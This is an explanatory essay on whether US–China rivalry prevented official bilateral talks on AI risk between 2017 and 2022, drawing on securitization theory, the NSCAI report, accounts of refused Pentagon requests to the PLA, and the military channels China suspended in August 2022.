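# Did US–China rivalry prevent cooperation on AI risk before 2023?

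## What does it mean to say that rivalry crowded out cooperation?

The United States and China have the world's two largest AI industries, and between 2017 and 2022 both governments came to treat AI as a matter of national security. In those years they held no official bilateral talks devoted to its risks; the first took place in Geneva in May 2024. But both endorsed the G20's AI Principles in 2019, China adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and scholars and former officials from the two countries kept meeting unofficially to discuss AI risks.

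A common explanation for the official silence is that rivalry crowded out cooperation. On this view, Washington and Beijing would have talked about AI risk, or gone further where they did cooperate, if they had been less hostile to each other. How plausible this counterfactual claim is depends on what counts as cooperation and on what governments at the time thought the risks of AI were.

The rivalry built up over about five years. On July 20, 2017 the Chinese government released a plan to take the lead in AI by 2030, and six months later the Pentagon named AI a key technology in its National Defense Strategy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019). The trade war began in 2018. China's leaders then saw AI as a field where state direction could help close the gap with the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).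 In May 2019 the US Commerce Department barred American firms from selling to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, without a license, and in October it did the same for several Chinese AI firms. Export controls later forced Huawei to delay a series of phones and sell its Honor brand, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot*. On October 7, 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

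### How an issue becomes a security issue

Political scientists call what happened to AI in these years "securitization". The fullest statement of the idea is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. They studied how people come to treat a threat as a matter of survival, and set aside whether the threat is real.

Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes the process with quotations from the book. Someone with authority, such as a minister, declares that something with a claim to survival faces an existential threat. The thing under threat is usually the state, though it can be an industry or a collective identity. The declaration is a "speech act", like a promise, because the speaker does something by saying it, in this case claiming permission for extraordinary measures. An audience, which may be the public or other members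 of the elite, then has to accept the claim. Until it does, Buzan and his co-authors call the declaration only a "securitizing move", which can fail. In their scheme, governments handle a political issue through ordinary budgets, laws and public argument, while a securitized issue is handled outside those procedures.

Wæver's 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* partly explains why this would be bad for bargaining with a rival. An official who invokes security "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to block the development in question. Wæver compares the situation to Clausewitz's account of war, in which going to war is a political decision, but a state that has gone to war must follow war's own grammar, because otherwise it fights less well and loses the political aim too. Applied to AI, this suggests that an official who has persuaded a legislature that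 the nation must win a technological contest will struggle to explain why it should also exchange information on safety with the opponent.

This makes crowding out plausible, but it isn't enough to predict that the two states wouldn't talk. Few subjects have been as thoroughly securitized as nuclear weapons, yet the Americans and Soviets negotiated over them for decades. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, recall that in the early 1960s the United States even shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorized nuclear detonation. Both sides saw a clear benefit in avoiding an accident, and the devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Anyone who argues that the United States and China did not talk because both had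 securitized AI therefore also has to explain why AI went differently from nuclear weapons.

### Securitization in Beijing and Washington

The main study of the Chinese side is Jinghan Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021). Zeng, a political scientist at Lancaster University, examined official Chinese statements on AI and concluded that the central government was securitizing the technology to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He traced this to old anxieties about technological weakness and to the regime's concern for its own security, and held that great-power tension intensified it. He also thought securitization might backfire by turning Chinese AI inward and damaging the industry the government wanted to promote.

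The audiences Zeng names are all domestic, and a campaign to spur provincial officials and entrepreneurs to act is compatible, at least in principle, with diplomacy abroad. The harm he identifies is to China's industry and its ambitions to lead, so his argument doesn't by itself establish that securitization prevented any international agreement on risk.

Zeng's use of securitization theory has also been criticized. In a later book, he argued that Chinese AI policy grew from the bottom up and that economic motives drove it more than geopolitical ones. Forsyth, in *Book Review*, argued that this account contradicts the theory, because securitization is the act of a unified national government and Zeng describes a decentralized, semi-chaotic one. The objection has some merit, but probably less than Forsyth thinks. In the theory, a speaker with authority has to win the assent of an audience,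 and a central government that can't simply give orders to its provinces and firms has more reason to persuade them. Forsyth also expected geopolitics to increasingly drive China's AI policies, even if it didn't at the start, and that point is harder to dismiss.

A good American example is the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security professionals who advised Congress and the President. Its *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, by Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, contains most of the elements that Buzan and his co-authors list. The threat is that China will surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade, which puts American prosperity, security, welfare and democratic values at stake. The audience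 is "the leaders in the U.S. government", whom the commissioners "have a duty to convince". Schmidt and Work ask for $40 billion for AI research, perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and armed forces and intelligence agencies that are "AI-ready" by 2025, and they dismiss "abstract criticism of industrial policy or fears of deficit spending".

This fits the theory only partly. An advisory commission can make a securitizing move, but Congress and the President have to complete it, and most of what Schmidt and Work requested was ordinary legislation and spending. The chip controls of October 2022 were closer to an exceptional measure, since the government cut off a lawful trade on grounds of national security. Press coverage could also use stronger language than officials did. When the Pentagon published a summary of its AI strategy in February 2019, Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch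 to Silicon Valley* (2019) described the Chinese threat in it as "existential". The Pentagon's own wording, which Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted, was alarming but concerned a loss of advantage rather than survival. It was that Chinese and Russian advances "threaten to erode our technological and operational advantages" and destabilize the international order.

The NSCAI also recommended talking to China. Its chapter on how to win the contest, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, proposed a regular, high-level science and technology dialogue with Beijing. The two sides would use it to look for joint work on problems such as climate change and to air complaints about particular uses of technology. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation Blueprint for Action* (2021) added a separate security dialogue on the testing, doctrine and use of AI-enabled weapons. That dialogue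 might also cover confidence-building measures, such as notifications or hotlines, which lower the chance of misreading a rival. The NSCAI wanted to keep the two dialogues apart so that disputes in the wider relationship would not affect talks about escalation.

They also said that China had resisted a strategic security dialogue "for nearly a decade". This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, the resistance began around 2011 or 2012, well before either government had a national AI strategy. That makes it less likely that the AI rivalry caused the resistance.

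A similar split appears in Chinese writing. In *The Future Has Come. Cooperation Hasn’t* (2019), An Gang, then an adjunct fellow at Tsinghua University, judged cooperation in developing AI "virtually impossible" given the state of relations at the time. He also proposed rules for emerging technologies, and arms control for their military uses, as topics for dialogue. These positions are consistent, because states can refuse to build a technology together and still discuss how to keep it from causing a war.

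### Official and unofficial channels

Diplomats classify such discussions by who takes part. In Track 1 talks, serving officials speak for their governments and can make commitments, answer for their armed forces and set up a hotline. In Track 1.5 talks, officials attend in a private capacity alongside outside experts, so they can hear or suggest ideas without speaking for their governments. Track 2 talks bring together scholars, former officials and other experts, and bind no government. Their results affect policy only if someone takes them to people in office and those people act on them.

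The boundary between Track 1.5 and Track 2 can blur, particularly in China, where many universities and think tanks work closely with ministries. Track 1 is easier to define, but it leaves out some official activity involving both countries. When American and Chinese diplomats negotiate a text at the G20, they speak for their governments, but many other countries take part and neither government controls the agenda. The silence before 2023 refers to the absence of bilateral Track 1 talks on AI.

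### What governments meant by AI risk

Readers in 2026 will probably take "AI risk" to include the danger that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, escapes its developers' control or helps someone build a weapon. Very little of what governments discussed between 2017 and 2022 was about either danger.

*The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021) identifies international competition, economic growth and social governance as the three strategic areas of China's 2017 AI plan, and describes the Chinese debate on AI ethics as still in its early stages. According to DigiChina's *Translation*, a white paper from CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, divided AI's dangers into those to cyberspace and those to national and social security. A national expert committee had issued eight governance principles, including fairness, privacy, and "security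 and controllability". An, who listed them, thought responsibility and controllability were the most likely to win international agreement.

American concerns were similar, with more about weapons. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) has chapters on autonomous weapons and the risks of AI-enabled warfare, on establishing justified confidence in AI systems, and on privacy and civil liberties. In their letter, Schmidt and Work worried about disinformation, cyberattacks, commercial drones turned into "smart weapons", and Chinese surveillance at home and abroad, but they did not mention a model acting against its makers.

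The deeper worry did exist outside government. In 2019, An asked whether humans might end up as slaves to machines, and warned of crises that "independent AI decision-making" could cause. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT changed official priorities, but it came at the very end of the period, on November 30, 2022, less than two months after the chip controls. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) finds that even then, the release aroused Chinese fears of falling behind and of threats to ideology and the regime. Bucknall and colleagues note that AI first became a topic for a meeting between the two presidents in 2023.

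This limits what rivalry could have crowded out. In 2019 the two governments might have discussed rules for autonomous weapons, the reliability of military systems, or limits on surveillance. They were very unlikely to agree on how to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, so the lack of such an agreement is poor evidence that rivalry prevented it.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that rivalry crowded out cooperation can mean quite different things, and evidence that sinks one version may leave another untouched.

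The strong version of the claim is that rivalry left no cooperation at all, so one good counterexample refutes it. Bucknall and colleagues use "cooperation" to cover both joint work and "coordination", in which parties acknowledge shared views and pursue common goals in parallel. By that definition, the G20 principles count. A defender of the strong version could reasonably answer that signing a non-binding text involves too little commitment to count, but joint research is harder to dismiss. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety, and it has held that place since, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. To exclude this research, the defender would have to restrict "cooperation" to dealings between the two governments, which would change the claim.

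The narrower, middle version of the claim is that rivalry prevented an official bilateral channel on AI risk. Supporters and critics agree that no such channel existed, so its absence alone doesn't settle the question. The claim would be stronger if records showed that one government proposed talks and the other refused because of the trade war, the export controls or some other quarrel, or that officials shelved a plan for such reasons. It would also be stronger if friendly pairs of governments had opened channels on AI risk in the same years. If they hadn't, the likelier explanation is that governments had little interest in the subject yet. The claim would also fail if evidence showed that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, which answers to the Communist Party and not to the government ministries, would have refused to discuss its systems with any foreign power, even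 a friendly one. The Geneva meeting took place while the chip controls were in force, so rivalry at that level was evidently not enough to rule out a channel in 2024. The meeting doesn't show whether it was enough in 2019, when interest in AI risk was much lower.

The weak version of the claim is that cooperation happened, but rivalry kept it shallower than it would otherwise have been. This version is the easiest to believe but the hardest to test, because almost any agreement could have been deeper. Testing it requires defining depth, for example as a duty to report, an exchange of test results, or a follow-up meeting with a budget. Supporting evidence would include drafts that lost such provisions when American and Chinese negotiators clashed, or participants who say they held back information or couldn't get permission to attend. If comparable agreements among close allies were just as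 shallow, that would count heavily against the claim.

All three versions depend on a comparison with a milder rivalry, which nobody can observe. The available comparisons are imperfect. The years before 2017 were somewhat calmer, but neither government had put AI risk on its diplomatic agenda. Other pairs of countries had less to fear from each other, but they also had less advanced AI. Other subjects, such as nuclear weapons or climate change, had longer diplomatic histories and better-understood dangers.

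It is also hard to decide what to hold fixed when imagining a milder rivalry. Part of the PLA's secrecy is presumably a response to the United States, so a milder rivalry might have reduced it. If so, secrecy and rivalry are not fully separate explanations. Rivalry may also have helped cooperation as well as hindered it. It made each government more suspicious of the other, but it was a large part of why senior officials paid attention to AI. The NSCAI, for example, proposed talks with China in a report about beating China. With less rivalry, the two governments might have trusted each other more but still not have met, because neither had seen a reason to.

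## Was there an official US–China channel on AI before 2023?

There was no official channel devoted to AI. In December 2020 John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general and then president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wrote of "a marked absence of any sustained government-to-government dialogue" on how AI affects national security. The remark comes from *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020), a pair of essays by Allen and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The two had been leading unofficial talks on military AI since October 2019.

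John Allen's wording does not rule out all official discussion of AI. "Sustained" allows for occasional exchanges, and "national security" allows for talks on civilian topics such as joint research. Later accounts suggest that any such contact was limited. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, calls the Geneva meeting of May 2024 the first official bilateral dialogue on AI. Chris Meserole, who helped start the unofficial talks while at Brookings, recalled "very limited communication in general, but especially on this issue" in the years around 2018.

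Meserole and John Allen had some reason to stress the gap, since their own project was meant to fill it. But Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, a Chinese participant who spoke alongside Meserole in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), described the situation in much the same way. Xiao said academics and think tanks should go ahead even though the government might not be ready to discuss the issue directly.

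### The Pentagon's two requests

In 2022 Gregory Allen revealed in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* that the US Defense Department had twice asked the Chinese military for a dialogue on reducing AI risk. The requests came while he was director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in 2018 to speed its adoption of AI. He wrote, "Both times the Chinese military refused to allow the topic on the agenda."

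Gregory Allen was mainly concerned about accidental war. He imagined a Chinese early-warning system that uses AI wrongly reporting an American surprise attack, leading China to launch what it believes is a counterattack. The Pentagon could not remove this danger by making its own systems more reliable. It would have needed to know how the PLA tested its systems and who was responsible for preventing accidents, and Allen said it knew very little about either.

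He added that the requests and refusals were unclassified, like nearly everything the United States tells China through formal channels, but that the US government had not publicly acknowledged them.

This account comes from one former official, Gregory Allen. He gives no dates, does not name the officials who made or refused the requests, and does not report what reason the PLA offered. He also does not say which agenda he means, though his wording suggests that the Pentagon wanted to add AI to a meeting the two militaries already held, which would have been a smaller request than a new forum.

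Other evidence makes the account plausible without confirming it. *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* (Haenle, 2021) describes reports that the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, had tried and failed three times to arrange talks with General Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. In May 2023 a senior Pentagon official said that China had refused more than a dozen requests for high-level dialogue since 2021, according to The Washington Times (2023). So it was fairly normal for China to refuse the Pentagon, at least from 2021. But these requests were for senior-level contact in general, and China could have refused them for reasons unrelated to AI.

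Austin's case also shows why a Chinese account would be useful. Chinese media said he had breached protocol by asking for Xu instead of the defense minister, Wei Fenghe. A PLA officer might likewise remember the two AI requests as badly timed or addressed to the wrong office. Still, Gregory Allen would have known about the requests from his job, and he described them under his own name when former colleagues could have contradicted him. The basic claim, that the Pentagon asked twice and the PLA declined, is probably right.

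### Why the foreign ministry could not answer for the PLA

American officials could in principle have raised the subject with Chinese diplomats. Gregory Allen argued that this would not have been a substitute for talking to the PLA, because the foreign ministry is part of the government and the PLA is not. Xi Jinping leads both, as president and as head of the Communist Party, but the ministry has no authority over the military. A Chinese diplomat can endorse a principle about military AI at the United Nations, but can't order a PLA research institute to explain its test procedures or promise that a PLA unit will follow a rule.

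The same arrangement led to the dispute over whom Austin should have met. Despite his similar title, China's defense minister ranks below the commission's vice chairmen and does not run the armed forces as the American defense secretary does. An American who wants to talk to someone with authority over Chinese weapons therefore has to go outside the ministries.

This limits what talks between diplomats could have achieved on accidents and escalation. It matters less for civilian subjects such as privacy or the reliability of commercial systems, which Chinese ministries were responsible for.

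### Public calls for talks

Meanwhile, people in both countries were publicly calling for official talks. The NSCAI made the most specific American proposal. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, part of its March 2021 report, it told the government to "discuss AI's impact on crisis stability" in the existing Strategic Security Dialogue with Russia and to "create an equivalent meaningful dialogue with China".

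Crisis stability means, roughly, that neither side in a confrontation feels pushed to strike first. The dialogue with Russia brought together several agencies from each side. It had traditionally covered nuclear arms control and doctrine, and more recently emerging technologies and space. The commissioners wanted military, diplomatic and security officials from the United States and China to meet in the same way. The Americans would explain how an unsafe system could cause unintended escalation, press for rigorous testing, and ask where the Chinese thought a conventional conflict might escalate out of control.

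They hoped this would lead to a permanent dialogue on confidence-building measures for AI weapons. One measure the NSCAI suggested was an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which would set rules for autonomous military systems. It was modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies followed rules to avoid collisions and provocations. Another idea was to build "automated escalation tripwires" into the systems, so that in certain situations they could not escalate a conflict unless a human intervened.

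The commissioners thought that China might be willing to hold formal talks on military AI. It had resisted a strategic dialogue for years, but they saw "increasing evidence" over the previous year that it was interested. Their evidence was thin. Chinese experts had taken an active part in several unofficial dialogues on the safety of military AI, which the commissioners describe in a note as "potentially signaling" a wish for official ones. They also relied on unofficial talks to judge whether China would promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, and reported that the Chinese participants had been hesitant to say so. With no official channel, the commissioners inferred the Chinese government's intentions from how professors and retired officials behaved in these talks.

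The clearest Chinese appeal for official talks came from Fu Ying. In November 2020, in *Cooperative Competition Is Possible Between China and the U.S.* (Fu, 2020), she wrote that the two militaries "should talk at the strategic level" to manage possible crises, and separately listed AI governance among the global problems that needed joint effort. Three weeks later, she combined the two subjects in her essay with John Allen. After discussing the dangers of AI weapons at length, she said it was important that the two countries "start official discussions" on international norms. She also wanted them to exchange and translate relevant documents and hold policy dialogues. Zheng reports in *China-US relations* that, at a Tsinghua forum in the same period, she called for "a very inclusive international governance committee" to draw up norms.

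Zhou Bo's calls for cooperation are harder to interpret. Zhou, a PLA senior colonel, told the podcast The Trialogue that he had worked on the Chinese military's relations with other countries for more than 30 years. In a 2020 *New York Times* article, which CSIS quotes, he wrote that the two sides would "almost certainly need to put more rules in place", including on AI. By that December he had retired and joined Tsinghua. He then argued in *China and US may be rivals, but cooperation is possible and desirable* (Zhou, 2020) that the United States had to lift its legal restrictions on exchanges with the PLA before the two countries could even start talking about cyberwarfare, space and AI. American law has limited such exchanges in operational areas since 2000, to avoid helping the PLA fight better.

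The condition makes Zhou's appeal less of an open invitation than his earlier article suggests. He may also have asked for more than was necessary. The Pentagon requested talks on AI twice while the law was in force, so its officials presumably thought the talks would be legal.

Gregory Allen was skeptical of such appeals. He thought China gained a good reputation by calling for dialogue, as it did by urging limits on military AI at the United Nations, while avoiding the drawbacks of taking part. That may be true of China as a whole, but the evidence doesn't show as much coordination as he assumed. Fu came from the diplomatic service, Zhou was retired or close to retirement, and neither could put an item on the PLA's agenda. Both may have sincerely wanted talks that the PLA didn't want.

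Fu's proposal also differed from the Pentagon's requests because it was mostly for the sort of discussion that foreign ministries hold, about norms, documents and policy. The requests Gregory Allen describes went from one military to the other, so the PLA's refusals do not show that Beijing would have rejected a civilian dialogue on AI governance. It is unclear whether anyone in Washington took up Fu's proposal.

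### The channels that did exist

The two governments had no AI channel, but they had plenty of other official contact, especially at the start of the period. In April 2017 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to replace the Obama administration's Strategic and Economic Dialogue with four new dialogues. Wang's *U.S.-China Relations* lists their subjects as diplomacy and security, economics, law enforcement and cybersecurity, and social and cultural issues. Each had met once by early October, according to China Daily's *Cooperation on security to increase* (2017).

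The reported topics of the economic dialogue did not include AI. Officials discussed steel, aluminum, poultry and services, and agreed to cooperate more on trade, investment, finance and macroeconomic policy, according to Conexión INTAL (2017), a trade publication of the Inter-American Development Bank. The State Department's announced agenda for the law enforcement dialogue did not include AI either. China-US Focus' *U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017) lists the agenda items as immigration, fugitives, narcotics, terrorism and cybersecurity.

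Cybersecurity was the closest of these subjects to AI, but the US attorney general, the acting secretary of homeland security and China's minister of public security led that dialogue. They could deal with hackers but had little to do with weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* notes that the American military seemed to want more opportunities to talk to the PLA about cyberspace than the dialogue gave it. The shortage of military contact on new technology was therefore not limited to AI.

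The diplomatic and security dialogue was a more natural place to discuss AI, because defense chiefs attended it. At its second meeting, in November 2018, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and Defense Secretary James Mattis received Yang Jiechi, China's senior diplomat, and Wei Fenghe. In *Remarks by Secretary of State Michael R. Pompeo* (2018), Pompeo described the dialogue as a place for "candid discussions on issues affecting the U.S.-China relationship". That was broad enough to include AI, and it may have come up. But the dialogue met only twice, 17 months apart, and the Trump administration abandoned it in 2019, as Haenle records. Even if AI came up both times, two meetings would not have been the sustained dialogue whose absence John Allen noted a year later.

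The two countries also had a science and technology agreement, signed in 1979 and renewed in 2018, that provided a framework for joint research between American and Chinese agencies. It could have covered AI research, but it was not designed for discussing military accidents or negotiating rules. The NSCAI called for a new science and technology dialogue, which suggests that its commissioners did not think the old agreement served those purposes.

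Contacts between the two militaries were the most relevant, since the PLA itself took part. They included:

- meetings on safety at sea under an agreement from 1998, and later a hotline, rules for unplanned encounters between ships and aircraft, and notice of major military activities;
- talks between the two joint staff departments, which first took place in late 2017, according to Pacific Forum;
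- a Crisis Communications Working Group, which met for the first time in October 2020 and which Zhou called the first acknowledgment by both sides that a crisis could break out between them;
- the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, whose 16th round took place by video in September 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of U.S. - PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2021).

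Working-level U.S. and Chinese officials met again in November 2021 to discuss the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S. and PRC Hold Working Level Meeting on DoD 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

These contacts were becoming less frequent. Haenle counted 41 military exchanges in 2014, the peak, and fewer than 20 a year under Trump. The remaining exchanges increasingly dealt with avoiding conflict, whereas earlier ones had also included joint disaster-relief exercises. They were mainly useful for keeping incidents between ships or aircraft from escalating. Haenle warned that even reopening the lapsed channels would leave newer areas, such as space and cyberspace, uncovered.

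The Defense Policy Coordination Talks, which covered defense policy in general, seem like the best place to have discussed AI. A Pentagon official responsible for China policy led the US side, and the deputy director of the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation led the Chinese side. Gregory Allen may have had the agenda of these talks in mind, though he doesn't say which talks he meant.

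### What China suspended in August 2022

Several of these channels closed in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. On August 5, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed eight steps in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). The first three canceled a talk between theater commanders, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the military meetings on safety at sea. The other five suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, and narcotics.

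The Chinese wording may have been milder than the official English suggests. In a US Air Force translation, the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan* (2022), China canceled a "phone call" between theater leaders and a "working meeting" between the defense departments. On that reading, China called off particular meetings and left open whether it would hold them again. But the Defense Policy Coordination Talks did not resume until January 2024, according to the US Air Force. That was more than two years after the previous round, though about ten months of the gap came before Pelosi's visit.

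Neither AI nor the science and technology agreement is among the eight items. AI's absence is unsurprising, because there were no AI talks to suspend. If there had been, they might not have survived. China was willing to stop talks on climate change even though both governments said they wanted to cooperate on it, and talks on military AI would have been at least as likely to be suspended.

The announcement also qualifies Gregory Allen's point about the foreign ministry, because the ministry did speak publicly about the PLA's meetings. But announcing a cancellation requires only instructions from above, while a useful discussion of AI accidents would have required detailed knowledge of Chinese weapons and permission to share some of it.

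The record supports part of the middle version of the crowding-out claim. The two governments had no official channel on AI, and if Gregory Allen is right, one asked for talks and the other refused. The record does not show that rivalry was the reason for the refusals. A general breakdown in communication is also a poor explanation for most of the period, since American and Chinese defense officials were still meeting in late 2021. They could have discussed AI at those meetings, and it is still unclear why the PLA kept it off the agenda.

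## Was rivalry the reason there was no official channel?

Rivalry could have kept AI off the agenda even while American and Chinese officials were still meeting. It could have made Washington doubt that talks were useful, or given Beijing reasons to withhold them or to fear what they would reveal. But other explanations have little to do with rivalry, and some of them fit the dates better.

### How rivalry could have blocked talks

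By 2020 the White House was openly suspicious of dialogue with China for its own sake. The Trump Administration's *U.S. Strategic Approach to the People's Republic of China* (2020), published that May, said the United States "sees no value in engaging with Beijing for symbolism and pageantry" and demanded tangible results. It argued that regular high-level dialogues since 2003 had failed to persuade China to keep its economic commitments. China had also promised in 2015 to stop government-directed hacking for trade secrets, yet in 2018 the United States and a dozen other countries blamed such hacking on people working with China's security ministry. The document therefore said any new agreement would need strict verification and enforcement. In *Lessons from the Trump Administration's Policy Experiment on China*, Hass (2020) traced the wider policy to a judgment that China's gains in power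 came at America's expense.

A first conversation about AI accidents could hardly have met that standard. At best, each side would have better understood what worried the other, and nobody can verify or enforce that kind of understanding.

But the same officials were willing to talk about danger. They promised to keep channels open "to reduce risks and manage crises", and they urged China to begin discussing arms control. The Stimson Center also listed arms control and crisis management among the few subjects on which American officials seemed eager for diplomacy with China. The Pentagon's two requests to the PLA were consistent with this policy. The Strategic Approach mentions AI as a tool for policing Xinjiang, a technology to keep from China through export controls, and a field in which the United States should lead. It doesn't seem to treat AI as a danger to discuss with Beijing, which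 suggests a lack of interest at least as much as distrust. Distrust probably mattered more for the kind of civilian policy dialogue that Fu Ying proposed six months later, since that would have produced mostly documents and norms.

Beijing often used dialogue as leverage. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) traces China's habit of suspending crisis channels to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. Stokes and Cooper (2020), in *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms*, give more recent examples. The two joint staffs held their dialogue only once, and China canceled the 2018 meeting to protest American sanctions on the PLA's equipment department. China had also twice cut the telephone link between the two defense establishments for long periods. The suspensions of August 2022 followed the same pattern.

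Withholding talks only works as pressure if the other side wants them more, and the Americans generally did. Pacific Forum (2022) reports that in June 2022 Austin urged Wei Fenghe to make more use of the existing crisis channels. Its commentator, however, thought another hotline would only give "false hope".

Leverage is a better explanation for why existing channels closed than for why an AI channel never opened, because a government that suspends talks to gain leverage benefits from having more talks to suspend. According to an article in War on the Rocks, China sees negotiating new crisis mechanisms as a useful way to repair relations, even though its leaders seem to doubt that rapid communication helps much in a crisis. The two militaries set up their Crisis Communications Working Group in 2020, a few months after China expelled American journalists and the United States closed the Chinese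 consulate in Houston. If Beijing thinks this way, it would have saved AI talks for a time when it wanted better relations.

Stokes and Cooper also make an argument that suggests the opposite. They draw on the economist Thomas Schelling, who described how a state can coerce an opponent by allowing some risk that a confrontation will get out of hand. They argue that China is willing to do this to weaker neighbors because it expects to control the escalation, and that it made crisis mechanisms a priority only for direct conventional conflict with American forces, where it could not be sure of control. By that reasoning, the PLA should have welcomed talks with the United States about AI accidents. Its refusals suggest that its officers did not yet take the danger very seriously, or that something else outweighed it.

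Fear of disclosure may be one reason. A military can't explain how it prevents AI accidents without saying something about how it tests its systems and where they fail. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that when the two governments were preparing new AI talks in 2026, former American officials argued that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The prospect that makes such talks attractive to Washington also gives PLA officers a good reason to avoid them. The PLA also stood to learn relatively little in return, because the Pentagon already published so much that Chinese analysts could read without disclosing anything themselves. By the time Gregory Allen wrote his CSIS article, the Pentagon had announced ethical principles for AI, revised its safety standards to cover the ways machine learning fails,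 and funded research on reliability.

A government can also suspect the other side's motive for talking. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, wrote in 2026 that China may see ambitious safety agreements as a covert way to contain its rise. The chip controls made that easier to believe. When the Biden administration announced more controls in January 2025, China Daily's *AI curbs show Biden's rejection of cooperation* (2025) accused it of having "gone through the motions" of cooperating. China Daily is a state newspaper defending its government, and the article was written after the period, but Chinese officials could easily have thought the same in October 2019, when Washington blacklisted several Chinese AI firms.

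Distrust also makes each side discount what the other tells it. Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022) cites a press report that Chinese officials dismissed American intelligence on the Russian build-up around Ukraine because they thought Washington was trying to divide them from Moscow. But the report also describes a case in which reassurance worked. In the autumn of 2020, many people in Beijing expected an American attack on Chinese outposts in the Spratly Islands. American officials told the Chinese directly that no attack was coming, and a Chinese defense spokesperson then said publicly that the United States did not intend to create a military crisis. The two governments managed to discuss something very sensitive when relations were about as bad as at any time in the period, presumably because the danger seemed immediate, whereas hardly anyone in either government saw an AI accident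 that way.

Meanwhile, the United States and its allies were building groups that excluded China. In 2018, Canada and France announced what became the Global Partnership on AI, to guide the responsible adoption of the technology. The United States was the last G7 country to join, in May 2020. According to Inquirer Technology's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020), Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said that shared democratic principles were important to counter China's record of "twisting technology" to threaten civil liberties. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020) announced that the G7 would launch the partnership "together with other democratic countries", a condition that China could not meet.

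This probably did not prevent bilateral talks. The United States negotiated with Moscow throughout the Cold War while leading an alliance against it, and it had endorsed the G20 principles alongside China a year earlier. At most, presenting AI ethics as a contest between democracies and autocracies made separate talks with Beijing harder to justify at home. No official seems to have cited this as the reason there were no talks.

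### Explanations that owe little to rivalry

The simplest alternative is that governments did not care enough about AI risk to set up a channel. This would explain why none of the four dialogues that Trump and Xi created in April 2017 was devoted to AI, although relations were then fairly good. It also fits the change after ChatGPT. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI*, published in July 2023 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urges the US government to negotiate measures with China to reduce the risks of military AI. Its account of recent progress opens with ChatGPT and image generators. By November, Biden and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI.

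Lack of interest can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Pentagon asked twice and the NSCAI recommended talks. The limited interest in Washington came mostly from people concerned about war. They therefore wanted to talk to the PLA, the part of the Chinese system least likely to agree.

Some people blame the lack of an official channel on the Trump administration's dislike of AI regulation. That dislike affected the Global Partnership. White House officials feared that the group would hurt American technology firms, even though its recommendations would not be binding, according to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020). France's digital minister had warned them that staying out would help China. The United States joined after about a year of negotiation, once it was clear that the partnership "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making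 body", as Kratsios put it.

This is an example of an American government avoiding AI cooperation with its closest friends. It is weaker evidence about talks with China, because a conversation about accidents doesn't regulate any company, and because concern about competing with China helped to overcome the objection. The Biden administration was much less hostile to regulation, yet it was in office for almost three years before it agreed on a channel. The second Trump administration has been as hostile as the first, yet *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes it holding talks with China while Trump publicly rejected such guardrails. Dislike of regulation was probably a very small part of the reason there was no official channel.

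A more practical explanation is that neither government had an agency able to hold the talks. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models are not the people who can make decisions about them. If this gap still existed in 2026, it was wider in 2019, when no government had an institute for testing frontier models.

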